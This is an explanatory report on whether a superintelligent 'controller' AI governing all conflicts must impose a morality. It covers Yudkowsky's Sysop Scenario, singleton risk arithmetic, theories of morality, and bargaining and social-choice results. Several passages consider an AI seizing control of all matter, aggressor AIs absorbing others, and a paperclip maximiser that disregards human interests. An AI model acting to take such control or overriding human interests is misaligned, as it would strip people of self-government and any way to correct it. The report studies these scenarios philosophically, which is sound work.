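# Whether a powerful governing AI must impose a morality on those it governs

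## The question and the proposal that raised it

The question is whether an artificial intelligence powerful enough to decide the outcome of any conflict among the people it governs must impose a morality on them. This imagined AI could keep the peace, share out land and energy, and stop an assault as it began. In 2001 and 2002, members of transhumanist mailing lists, who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, argued about what rules such an AI would follow and whose values those rules would express. Their argument continued much older disputes in political philosophy about whether a state can treat its citizens' different ways of life even-handedly and what entitles it to make anyone obey.

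In this report, the *controller* is the AI, and the *governed* are everyone whose conduct or share of resources its rules determine. A person's *interests* are the things that make life go better or worse for that person, such as health, safety, living space or being left alone. Two people have a *conflict of interest* when no arrangement can fully meet the interests of both. This can happen even if nobody is wicked. In a dry year, for example, a river may not have enough water both to irrigate a farm upstream and to keep flowing for a fishing village downstream. An *allocation rule* determines whose interest gives way, for example by splitting the water equally or letting whoever used it first keep it.

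People also differ over what makes a life worth living. Philosophers call views on this, such as a religion or an ideal of self-reliance, *conceptions of the good*. These views complicate conflicts of interest because they affect what people will accept as compensation. The farmer can pay the villagers for their losses if they only want to sell fish, but money won't compensate them if they hold the river sacred.

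No AI holds the controller's power today, but existing systems already rank and allocate. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes software that helps officials distribute housing and visas, software that determines whose speech gets amplified on platforms, and a four-foot boundary in Meta's virtual world that keeps other people's avatars at a distance.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. The machine might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions while people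 pursued their own goals. A controller need not be a singleton. For example, an AI that settled every dispute on Earth would not be one if there were independent space colonies within reach.

### The Sysop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described the controller that set off the mailing-list argument. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) sets out a near-book-length design for "Friendly" AI, meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them. Towards the end, Yudkowsky guessed that such an AI, once it had far outgrown human intelligence, would probably make itself the operating system of the Solar System. He called this the Sysop Scenario, after the "system operator" who looks after a shared computer.

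The comparison with an operating system is fairly exact. A program on an ordinary computer can write to the disk only by sending a request to the operating system. The operating system either carries out the request or returns an error, as it does when a program tries to overwrite another program's memory. In the Sysop Scenario, matter takes the place of the disk and people take the place of the programs. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, explained that each person would own a stock of "computronium", matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and would control it through the Sysop's interface. An attempt to violate someone else's rights would produce an error message.

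On this account, nobody would notice the Sysop most of the time. *Creating Friendly AI* gives the example of a man who dislikes interference. The interface could become transparent to him, and he could do whatever he liked with his own mass until he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house. He could not escape the Sysop by leaving, however. When Justin Corwin, another list member, asked why he could not run away from the Sysop's space, Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* that a starship needs matter, that all the matter in the Solar System would be "SysopMatter", and that the tools on board would make more of it at the destination.

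The laser is an easy case, and list members soon found harder ones. Corwin wanted to simulate minds of roughly human intelligence for a game theory experiment in which most of them would get hurt, and then delete them. Yudkowsky said no, because minds of that kind would be citizens, and Corwin would have to run his experiment at a level of detail too coarse to create any. Robert Bradbury proposed manufacturing a conscious companion who would dismantle herself after 24 hours and would have a built-in memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky called this "probably child abuse", though he could imagine a woman who had freely come to accept such a fate for a copy of herself. So an interface that only blocks harm without consent still has to determine which beings count and what counts as their consent. Yudkowsky more or less granted this. When another member complained that nobody knew what the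 Sysop would forbid, he answered that what mattered was how far one expected it to decide such things correctly.

### Why one controller and not many

Yudkowsky expected a single controller because he thought having several would end in disaster, not because central power attracted him for its own sake. He started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which trillions of uploaded minds live peacefully in separate communities called polises. Egan does not explain the peace, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would last. He imagined every advanced AI becoming the operating system of its own polis, so that everyone could choose a definition of Friendliness and live under it. Most of these AIs would be good, and some would be bad but keep to themselves. Sooner or later, one would be an aggressor and would swallow everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to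 turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

A little arithmetic shows how much work the number of AIs does. If each of *n* independent AIs has a chance *p* of being an aggressor, then the chance that none of them is one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one aggressor is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1%, this comes to about 10% for ten AIs, about 63% for a hundred, and over 99% for five hundred. A single controller with the same 1% chance of turning out badly looks much safer.

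The calculation depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the AIs are independent of one another. If all hundred were copies of one design, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one aggressor would fall back towards 1% (although if one were an aggressor, all hundred would be). The second is that one aggressor could overwhelm the rest. If it took five acting together, the danger would drop from 63% to about 0.3%.

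Whether one is enough depends on whether attack beats defence at the limits of technology, and Yudkowsky admitted that it could go either way. He thought strong defences would bring a different evil, because a society could then torture its own members undisturbed. Brian Atkins, his colleague at the Singularity Institute, was more confident that attack would win. In *Re: Stem Cell Debate*, Atkins (2001) argued that the only full protection in a world of self-improving minds is to be as intelligent as the most intelligent of them, because anyone cleverer can invent a weapon that you cannot stop. Even among equals, he argued, a group could gang up on one member. Atkins described how defence might fail but did not show that it must.

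A singleton's failure could also be harder to escape than a state's. Bostrom credits singletons with solving problems that many separate powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races or a wasteful scramble to colonise space. But he points out that a bad state today has neighbours that may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life could be better, whereas a bad singleton has none. A contributor to the thread *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* raised a related worry that the Sysop might run into something deadly while looking for threats, and that humanity would die with it because people lacked the dispersal and freedom that could have saved some of them.

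The single controller is the better bet, then, only if its chance of going wrong is lower than the chance of ruin among many. Yudkowsky (2000) had been willing to accept very poor odds on this. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, he imagined a thousand people who each wanted to become a superintelligence. If they fought it out, each would have a 0.1% chance of winning, whereas a trusted Sysop might have a 30% chance of working. The 0.1% follows only if the contestants are equals and the contest leaves a single winner. He didn't explain how he got the 30%. Someone who expected the thousand to bargain or reach a stalemate would have no reason to accept the comparison.

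### Worley's objection and Yudkowsky's answer

There may be something wrong with living under a single controller, even if the odds favour one. Gordon Worley made this objection in *Sysop vs. Liberty* (Worley 2001) on 15 March 2001, within an hour of Yudkowsky's message about computronium and three months before version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*. He complained that his own nanobots would build his own computronium, and the Sysop would then tell him what he could not do with it. He believed that most of the troubles in history came from people controlling resources that did not belong to them, and that anarchy produces the best results. The usual reply is that people are too slow and too stupid for anarchy, but he thought this would no longer apply once everyone was superintelligent. He saw a choice between living free at the risk of destruction and living in a cage, safe from nearly everything.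 He thought either would be better than the present, which he described as a cage with spikes pointing inwards, but he chose freedom and its risk.

Later that day, Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, quoted Yudkowsky's standing challenge to critics of this sort, which was to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would not let them do. Intangibles, such as having nanobots fully under their control, did not qualify. The challenge is a good one against anyone who fears a meddling Sysop. It is weaker against Worley, because it excludes what he was asking for, which was full control of his nanobots. He objected to the veto itself, however rarely the Sysop used it.

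Jim Fehlinger challenged the proposal on different grounds. The Sysop would have to keep growing to out-think any conspiracy among its clients, and over an eternity it might change in ways nobody had foreseen. He asked whether the clients could then agree unanimously to leave it behind. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would have programmed the AI to be a Sysop. A Sysop is a Friendly superintelligence that has concluded that the arrangement serves people best, and if the arrangement broke down, it would give up the role and let them go. The scenario was his prediction of what a benevolent AI would choose, given his picture of the facts, and not part of the definition of benevolence.

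*Creating Friendly AI* makes the same point by calling the scenario "subgoal content", which means something worth having only for its expected results. If someone showed that independent AIs posed no danger, or that a Sysop would not help, the reason for having one would disappear. Yudkowsky also listed claims that, if true, would count in favour of many separate civilisations, including that no single entity can be trusted with power, that people who hate Sysops would suffer more frustration under one than victims would suffer without it, and that implementing any one underlying moral rule is morally unacceptable. He called all of these factual statements. That suits the claim about trust well enough, but it is hard to see what observation could settle whether implementing a single moral rule is unacceptable.

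This answer clears Yudkowsky of one charge, that he was drafting a constitution for everybody else. He told Bradbury that he was not a Sysop and that building a Friendly AI did not mean getting to make the rules. But the answer moves the decision to the AI and does not establish whether the AI would be entitled to make it. It also changes Worley's complaint from a claim of right over his own property into an amount of frustration with the Sysop, which other people's suffering can outweigh.

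By the end of the year, Yudkowsky (2001) had tired of defending the idea and, in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, told the list to consider the Sysop Scenario "junked". He explained that many readers could not help picturing the Sysop as a tribal chief who hands out favours and enjoys bossing people about; he did not say that the case for the scenario had failed. In a second message that day, he compared it with Worley's alternative, the "Unix Scenario", in which the lowest level of reality enforces similar limits without a conscious mind. He found this less plausible but conceded that it frightened people less. He also asked what difference it made, apart from human psychology, whether a mind or a law of physics stopped you from hurting someone. In June 2002, during a quarrel with Eugen Leitl over whether absolute enforcement is evil in itself, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry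 beaver?*, said that he had already stopped talking about the scenario and that only inertia from his earlier writings kept it going.

### Three separate questions

The Sysop proposal raised problems that any controller would face, so they remained after the proposal was dropped. People on the lists tended to argue about several of them at once. Three need separate treatment, because answering one does not settle the others.

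*Must allocation amount to a morality?* Some conflicts are disagreements about facts. *Creating Friendly AI* imagines a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both want fewer accidents. An AI could find out which side is safer and direct traffic there, and neither party would lose anything it cared about. The farmer and the fishing village, however, may agree on every fact about the river and still need someone to decide who goes short. Yudkowsky's own sketch had to begin with an allocation rule, an equal share of the Solar System for every living person. It is still an open question whether such a rule amounts to a morality or is only a convenient way of keeping order.

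*How far do the rules reach?* A controller has *direct control* over an act if it can stop the act as it happens. In his reply to Corwin about the starship, Yudkowsky extended direct control to wherever the travellers might go, but he did not explain why they should obey if they ever got beyond it. A controller's power to prevent an act is different from a person's obligation not to do it, and the power might exist without the obligation.

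*Can a benevolent controller avoid imposing values?* To do people good, it needs some idea of what is good for them. Yudkowsky's shorthand for Friendliness included ending "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He knew that some people think pain is necessary for growth, but he thought they were wrong. He wrote that the AI would have to work out who was mistaken, or decide that it did not matter because such choices belong to each individual. A religious community that claims authority over how its members live would see leaving the choice to individuals as imposing a value too.

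## What makes a set of rules a morality

Whether an allocation rule amounts to a morality depends on the meaning of "morality", which people use in at least two senses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* (2025), Bernard and Joshua Gert distinguish a descriptive sense from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a group endorses or that a person accepts for themselves. An anthropologist can report, without recommending that code, that a society's morality puts loyalty above preventing harm. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain conditions, which theorists specify differently. Possibly no society has ever lived by this code, and moral sceptics think it doesn't exist.

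An outsider can accept a description of a group's morality without drawing any conclusion about how to behave, as an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out. But someone who accepts an account of morality in the normative sense has to regard some behaviour as immoral, perhaps including behaviour that tempts them.

This report uses *morality in the normative sense* to mean the rules that people ought to follow, whether or not they do. *Morality in the functional sense* means any set of rules that serves the same function as a morality, even if the rules are incorrect. The functional sense is close to the descriptive one, but it does not require any group to endorse the rules, because the governed might not endorse the controller's rules.

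Not every code of conduct is a morality. Philippa Foot suggested that moral principles are serious and concern human good and harm. She was replying to the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that a man's moral principles are simply the universal principles he acts on. As Mary Midgley recounts in *Is Moral a Dirty Word* (1972), Foot objected that never treading on the lines between paving stones would not be a moral principle, even if someone always kept to it and expected others to do the same.

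### Rules for living together and ideals of life

J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), distinguished a broad sense of "morality" from a narrow one. In the broad sense, a person's morality is the set of principles that ultimately guide their choices. In the narrow sense, it is a set of constraints meant mainly to protect other people's interests, which the person experiences as checks on what they would otherwise do. A hermit's promise to repay a loan belongs to his morality in both senses, while his vow of silence belongs to it only in the broad sense.

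Any AI with settled principles has a morality in the broad sense. Yudkowsky said during his 2002 quarrel with Eugen Leitl that a moral system is a moral system regardless of how many nodes it runs on, and in that sense he was right. In the narrow sense, whether an AI's principles count as a morality depends on what they do for other people.

Strawson's *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961) had already made a similar distinction, between ideals of life and the rules of social morality. People form pictures of an ideal life, such as devotion to duty, personal honour, retreat from the world or the cultivation of luxury. These pictures conflict, one person can be drawn to several, and Strawson thought it futile to try to combine them into one. Social morality is different because any community depends on its members regularly doing what others expect of them. On what Strawson called the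 minimal interpretation, morality consists of the rules a community needs to exist. On this view it is a public convenience, which matters because people need it for everything else they care about.

Strawson found this idea useful but inadequate, because it would also cover a society where the masters make all the demands and the slaves get nothing in return. A slave there may be obliged to obey, but hardly morally obliged. Strawson therefore added two conditions. First, a moral system must make some demands on others that serve the interests of each person it binds, so even the slave has some claims on the master. Second, most people under the system must accept at least some of its demands as real obligations. A few skilled hypocrites can take the benefits and comply only when it suits them, but if everyone did so, no system of moral demands would be left.

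That last point holds in human societies, where rules survive largely because people are willing to follow them. It may not hold under an AI with direct control, which could keep its rules in force even if everyone it governed saw them only as an obstacle. On Strawson's account, such rules would not be a morality, even if they kept the peace.

### The job that moralities do

Functional accounts identify morality by what it does. Thomas Hobbes gave an early one in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that without a common power to restrain them, people compete for the same things, distrust each other and strike first, and even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth. People therefore have reason to adopt rules such as seeking peace when others will, giving up as much liberty as others give up in return, and keeping agreements. Hobbes called the study of these rules the true moral philosophy,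 but he thought people could not rely on them without a sovereign strong enough to punish violators.

G. J. Warnock, in *The Object of Morality* (1971), put more weight on limited sympathy. Resources, knowledge and intelligence are in short supply, but people also tend to care about themselves and a few others, and not much about anyone else. Warnock thought that morality exists to make the human predicament less bad, mainly by counteracting this lack of sympathy. Philip Kitcher gives a historical version of this account in *The Ethical Project* (2011). Early humans had enough altruism to live in small groups but not enough to do so easily, so they invented rules to remedy failures of altruism, and later generations kept revising them. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to explain morality without relying on sympathy. He argued that self-interested people can all do better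 by accepting limits on how they pursue their interests, so long as others accept them too. On his account, moral rules are the limits that rational bargainers would agree on.

These accounts differ over how much people would still need morality under a controller. If the main problem is fear of attack, an AI that could stop every attack would solve most of it. If the main problem is limited sympathy, much of it would remain, because the farmer upstream can ruin the fishing village without attacking anyone.

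Gert and Gert have doubts about defining morality by its function. They suspect that theorists who do this often describe what they think a morality ought to do. Some actual moralities do that badly, although a functionalist can reply that a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. It is harder to answer the objection that many obviously nonmoral judgments also help societies run smoothly.

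### Evidence from 60 societies

If morality exists to make cooperation possible, people everywhere should approve of cooperating. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested this on anthropologists' records of 60 societies from six regions. It examined seven kinds of cooperative behaviour drawn from game theory: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. The researchers searched an archive for passages about ethics and norms and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all and recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs the two had judged relevant, and all three discussed their differences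 until they agreed.

Of the 962 observations, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people among whom stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance. Approval of respecting property appeared in the records of 54 societies, helping kin in 47, helping the group in 44, reciprocity in 43, deference in 35, bravery in 32, and dividing disputed resources in only nine.

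The last figure matters most for a controller, because many allocation rules divide disputed resources. It is based on just 17 paragraphs, and the readers' initial codings agreed least on this category. Their agreement was 0.14, compared with 0.75 for property, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The third reader had counted sharing of any kind, while the intended definition covered only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute.

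The other 51 societies may well have had rules of this kind that no anthropologist recorded. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, which suggests that some values went unrecorded in societies with fewer. But their coding rules also made approval easy to find, since a mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval of respecting property.

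Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank these values when they conflict, but their impression was that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. In a comment published with their article, the philosopher David Wong gives an example of disagreement within a single tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness over his father. A controller could not determine whether the son should report his father merely from the fact that people everywhere value both family and property.

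Other commentators doubted that cooperation covers the whole of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued that the theory requires people to moralise only cooperation, so showing that they moralise it is not enough. People everywhere seem to have moral views about sex and what happens to the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban pointed to moral rules that get in the way of cooperation, such as the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents deals that could benefit both sides. They also cited an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The harder-working player thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. In reply, Curry and colleagues predicted that many sexual rules would turn out to serve cooperation, but agreed that nobody had yet shown this for every moral phenomenon.

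The study is good evidence that managing cooperation and conflict is a large part of what moralities do, but much weaker evidence that it is all they do. Wong suggests that moralities may also help people order their own motives around an ideal of a worthwhile life, the kind of ideal that Strawson set apart from social morality.

### Law, prudence, etiquette and locked gates

Law also manages conflict, so managing conflict cannot be what distinguishes morality from law. Law is usually distinguished by its written rules, penalties and officials, but H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), looked for a deeper difference. A gunman can force you to hand over your wallet, but his threat does not give you an obligation to do so. Hart denied that a legal system is just a gunman on a larger scale, because its officials, at least, must treat its rules as standards for criticising themselves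 and each other. A developed legal system also has rules that determine what counts as law, who can change it and who decides disputes. Morality has no equivalent rules, so a parliament cannot make lying wrong from next Monday in the way it can make parking on a certain street illegal.

Joseph Raz argued in *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985) that every legal system involves a claim to legitimate authority, even where the claim is false. Besides threatening people, lawmakers claim that people have a duty to obey and that the official decision replaces the reasons they would otherwise act on. Raz compared this to two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator and then have to act on her decision, whoever they think was right. A controller could claim this kind of authority, or it could enforce its rules without claiming any.

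The controller's code would also be closer to law than to morality because the controller would have the authority to settle disputes. Gert and Gert compare professional basketball, in which a foul is whatever the referee calls a foul, with a casual game without a referee. They think morality is like the casual game, because people go on disagreeing about some moral questions and nobody has the authority to end the argument. A court can settle such a question when people need an answer, but that doesn't make its answer the uniquely correct moral one. The same would be true of a controller's rulings, even if it had one for everything.

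*Prudence* is easier to separate from morality, because it concerns a person's own interests. A shopkeeper who gives honest change only to keep her customers is being prudent. *Etiquette* covers things like how to greet people and when to pick one's teeth, which Hobbes called "small morals". Breaches of etiquette are usually less serious than moral wrongs, and its rules plainly vary from group to group.

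A *physical constraint* differs from all of these because nobody can disobey it. A locked gate keeps a trespasser out without any claim that he ought to stay out, and it works just as well on animals. But somebody decided where to put the gate and who would get a key, and that decision can favour one person's interests over another's. The Sysop's error messages would have worked in much the same way.

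### Six test cases

These accounts suggest five conditions for testing a set of rules:

- *Ranking*: when people's interests conflict, the rules treat those interests as claims and determine which gives way.
- *Guidance*: the rules tell people what to do, and people are able to break them.
- *Protection*: the rules protect some interest of everyone who is subject to them.
- *Acknowledgement*: most of those people accept at least some of the rules as obligations, and not only as threats.
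- *Independence*: the rules hold even if no authority has laid them down, and no authority can repeal them.

The functional accounts all make managing conflicts between people central. A set of rules that ranks people's claims across their lives together therefore counts here as a morality in the functional sense, even if it is a bad one. The other conditions mark morality in a fuller sense. Psychologists disagree about independence. As Gert and Gert report, Elliot Turiel thought people distinguish moral rules from mere conventions partly by their independence, but others doubt the distinction is so clean.

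| Case | Ranking | Guidance | Protection | Acknowledgement | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Slightly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Queue | Yes, by arrival | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Auction | Yes, by bids | Yes | Only for those who can pay | Among bidders | No |
| Arbitration code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if fair | Yes, if the parties agreed to it | No |
| Law of physics | No | No | No | No | Yes |
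| Paperclip machine | No | Possibly | No | No | No |

A traffic light mainly solves a problem that all drivers share, since everyone wants some order and few care which. Setting its timing begins to rank people's claims. If the main road gets sixty seconds and the side street gets ten, people on the side street wait longer for the convenience of those on the main road. A queue ranks people more openly, but only by when they arrived, so someone in severe pain at the back of a pharmacy queue depends on whether others are willing to let them through. People can form a queue without anyone making it a rule, although the shop could replace it with numbered tickets.

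An auction gives priority to whoever bids the most. Gauthier called a perfectly competitive market a "morally free zone", because people in it can pursue their own interests to everyone's benefit without any moral constraint. But he assumed that traders already owned what they brought to the market and could not use force or fraud. If the farmer and the villagers bid for the river's water, the result depends on how much money each has, but the auction doesn't determine whether they came by that money fairly. Similarly, an arbitration code can bind two parties who have agreed to it, but their duty to keep that agreement comes from outside the code.

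Queues, auctions and arbitration codes therefore do part of what a morality does and rely on other rules for the rest. A controller that settled every conflict could not leave those other rules to someone else.

A law of physics can affect who gets what without ranking anyone's claims. Water reaches a farm before the village below it because water runs downhill, and no one has weighed the farmer's interests against the villagers'. If a controller could redirect the water but chose not to, that order would also result from a decision.

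The last case is a machine that allocates everything to making paperclips. It would settle every conflict over resources by giving people none, and it might order them to keep away from its steel. But it would not rank people's claims, because it would give their interests no weight. It would still have a morality in Mackie's broad sense and might follow it faithfully. Billy Brown (1998), in *RE: Singularity: AI Morality*, argued that an AI with a single system for choosing its goals and methods would never knowingly violate its own ethics, but in this case that consistency would only make things worse for people. For a controller's rules to be a morality in the functional sense, the controller must therefore take people's interests into account as well as have the power to decide every conflict.

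### The weak, middle and strong claims

The charge that a controller must impose a morality can mean three different things:

- The *weak claim* is that the controller's rules rank people's claims, so that when interests conflict, some give way to others.
- The *middle claim* is that the rules rank people's claims and also tell people how they ought to act.
- The *strong claim* is that the rules do both of these things and also favour a disputed view of the good life.

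Showing that a controller needs rules for settling conflicts does not show that it must tell people how to live, but a shift in the meaning of "morality" makes the two easy to confuse. Someone might argue that a controller has to settle conflicts, that rules for settling conflicts are a morality, and that the controller must therefore impose its own morality on everyone and tell them how to live. In the second step "morality" means a ranking of claims, but in the conclusion it includes an ideal of life. Wong argues more generally in *Morality, Definition of* that arguments about the force and content of morality often take one definition for granted, and that variation in the word's meaning undermines them.

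Proving the weak claim does not prove the middle one. A controller could operate sluices on the river, sending half the water to the farm and letting the other half flow on to the village. It would have given the farm and the village equal priority, and each would get less than it wanted. But it would not have told anyone how to behave. The farmer could not take more than half, but nobody would have told him that it was wrong to try, and he could go on believing that all the water was rightfully his.

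Now suppose the controller removes the sluices and announces that the farmer ought to take no more than half. The middle claim is true of this controller, because its rules are about how people ought to act. Whether the farmer really has that obligation is a separate question, about morality in the normative sense.

The strong claim still does not follow. The controller may have chosen equal shares because they were simple and both sides could plan around them, without any view on whether farming or fishing makes for a better life. Villagers who hold the river sacred might object that dividing it at all treats it as a mere resource, and so takes sides against their religion. They may be right, but they would need to show that the rule favours one conception of the good over another, not just that the controller told the farmer what he ought to do.

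## Whether settling conflicts of interest requires a morality

There is a short argument for the weak claim, that a controller's rules rank people's claims:

1. Some people's interests conflict, so no option is best for everyone.
2. Whatever an all-powerful controller does about a conflict, including nothing, settles who gives way.
3. Settling conflicts consistently amounts to following a rule that weighs people's claims.
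4. A rule that weighs people's claims does the work of a morality.

If all four premises are true, the controller has a morality in the functional sense, whether or not anyone meant to give it one.

### Scarcity and inaction

Interests might stop conflicting if technology made everything plentiful. In March 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that each living person's share of the Solar System's matter was billions, if not quadrillions, of times what one superintelligent mind would need until the universe ended or new territory opened up. That might be enough to end most quarrels over resources if the number of minds stayed fixed, but a mind that runs on a computer can copy itself. If the number of copies keeps doubling, a share of a billion times the minimum is used up after thirty doublings, and a share of a quadrillion times the minimum after fifty.

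Yudkowsky had recognized the problem six months earlier. When another list member predicted an age of abundance, he agreed with Eugen Leitl's objection that the Solar System doesn't have that many atoms. Minds might run a million or a billion times faster than ours, and some people would still want to reproduce, so they could easily use up everything within the first few hours.

Some conflicts would remain however much matter there was, and one is enough for the argument. A second river would not satisfy villagers who hold the first one sacred, and two people who each want to be the best chess player alive cannot both succeed.

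A controller that could change the outcome of a conflict and does nothing has still determined that outcome. This may seem too strong, because most people see a difference between harming someone and failing to help. Pushing a stranger into a river is worse than not throwing him a rope. That difference may make the controller less to blame for what it allows, but the premise is only about who determines the outcome.

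A controller that only keeps the peace and leaves the farmer and the villagers to bargain still affects who wins. The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale made this point about states in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He argued that by protecting property, the law gives owners the power to withhold what other people need, and so shapes the terms on which everyone bargains. The farmer can hold out for a high price because the controller would stop the villagers from breaking his dam.

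The premise has limits, because the controller may not know about a conflict, or its designers may have left it unable to intervene in some kinds of conflict. Someone else then settles the matter, perhaps a court or just the stronger neighbour, and the AI is not a controller in that conflict.

### Three people and three options

Suppose a controller has to choose between three ways of dividing a resource among three people, A, B and C. The numbers in the table show how well each person's life would go, on a scale that everyone accepts for now.

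| Option | A | B | C | Sum | Worst-off person | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 3 | 2 | 25 | 2 | 120 |
| Q | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 150 |
| R | 10 | 8 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 240 |

No option is best for everyone, since A does best under P, B under R and C under Q. A controller that adds up welfare chooses P, which leaves C with only 2. One that cares most about whoever is worst off chooses Q, and one that multiplies the three welfare numbers chooses R. Multiplying favours higher welfare but counts heavily against any option that leaves someone close to zero.

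The product comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) worked out what two rational people would agree to under certain conditions. Nash multiplied together each person's gain over what they would have if they failed to agree. The table sets this fallback at zero for everyone. Suppose instead that C is entitled to 3 from the start. The controller then has to rule out P, which would give C less than that. Under R, C gains nothing beyond the entitlement, so the product is 10 × 8 × 0 = 0. Under Q it is 6 × 5 × 2 = 60, so Q wins. The winner changes from R to Q when C's entitlement passes 1.8, where both products are 96.

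If A is entitled to 9 and the others to nothing, the controller has to rule out Q, and P beats R by 66 to 24. The same rule can therefore select any of the three options, depending on what people are entitled to at the start.

Human bargainers can look for the fallback by asking what would happen if talks broke down, but this favours whoever minds a breakdown least. R. B. Braithwaite, in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), imagined a pianist and a trumpeter in neighbouring flats who have to divide the evenings between them for practice. The pianist prefers silence to both playing at once, and the trumpeter has the opposite preference. Braithwaite's solution gave the trumpeter more evenings. The philosopher John Rawls objected that a division based on people's power to threaten each other cannot count as just.

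A controller decides what happens if talks fail, so it cannot treat that fallback as a fact it has discovered. It has to choose what each party is entitled to at the start before it can apply Nash's rule.

### What rankings leave out

A controller might try to avoid comparing people's welfare by asking them only to rank the options. A would rank them P, R, Q, while B would rank them R, Q, P and C would rank them Q, R, P. If they vote on two options at a time, R wins, because A and B prefer it to Q, and B and C prefer it to P. But suppose P gave C 4 instead of 2, so that C preferred P to R. Two of the three people would then prefer P to R, two would prefer R to Q, and two would prefer Q to P. Whichever option the controller chose, most people would prefer a different one.

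The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem, in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), covers every method of turning individual rankings of at least three options into a collective ranking. Arrow wanted a method to meet these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have, and always produces a complete and consistent ranking. If X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
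- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of Z.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever everyone else wants.

Each condition looks reasonable, but Arrow showed that no method can meet them all. A controller that uses only rankings, and has to handle whatever rankings people have, must therefore give up one of the conditions. It can still choose, and some ways of choosing are better than others. Majority voting, for example, works well if the options lie along a line, like tax rates, and each of an odd number of voters prefers rates closer to their own favourite.

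Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, suggests in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that Arrow's theorem may matter less for AI. He says the theorem results from two constraints that AI systems may be able to escape. One is that people's preferences cannot be compared, and the other is "incentive compatibility", the need to give people a reason to report their preferences truthfully. The second is not part of Arrow's theorem, which takes people's true rankings as given. A later theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite deals with misreporting. An AI that could read everyone's mind would still face Arrow's problem if it used only their rankings.

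The other constraint does matter, and the economist Amartya Sen showed why in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Even if the controller knows how strongly each person feels on their own private scale, Arrow's problem remains until there is some way to compare one person's welfare with another's. Different rules need different comparisons. To find the largest sum, the controller must compare gains and losses, such as A's gain from moving from R to P with B's and C's losses. To protect the worst-off person, it must know who is worst off. Nash's rule needs neither comparison once it has a fallback, because doubling every number on A's scale doubles the product for every option and leaves the order of the options unchanged.

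The table shows how much can depend on the comparison. Suppose each unit of A's welfare counts for *w* units of anyone else's. The sums are then:

- P: 20*w* + 5
- Q: 6*w* + 10
- R: 10*w* + 11

P has the largest sum if *w* is above 0.6, and R has the largest if it is below. Q never has the largest sum, because R's is always larger. Sen thought that rough comparisons like this are often possible. People can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if they don't know exactly how to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. A controller that maximised the sum could likewise reject Q without knowing the exact weight, but to choose between P and R it would need to know whether the right weight was above or below 0.6.

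The AI would also have to decide what the numbers measure. If they measure satisfaction, they may understate what deprived people need because, as Sen pointed out, people often learn to want only what they think they can get.

### Harsanyi and Rawls

A controller that could compare everyone's welfare exactly would still have to choose a rule for settling conflicts of interest. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both looked for an impartial rule by imagining someone who chooses without knowing which person they will be, but they reached different answers.

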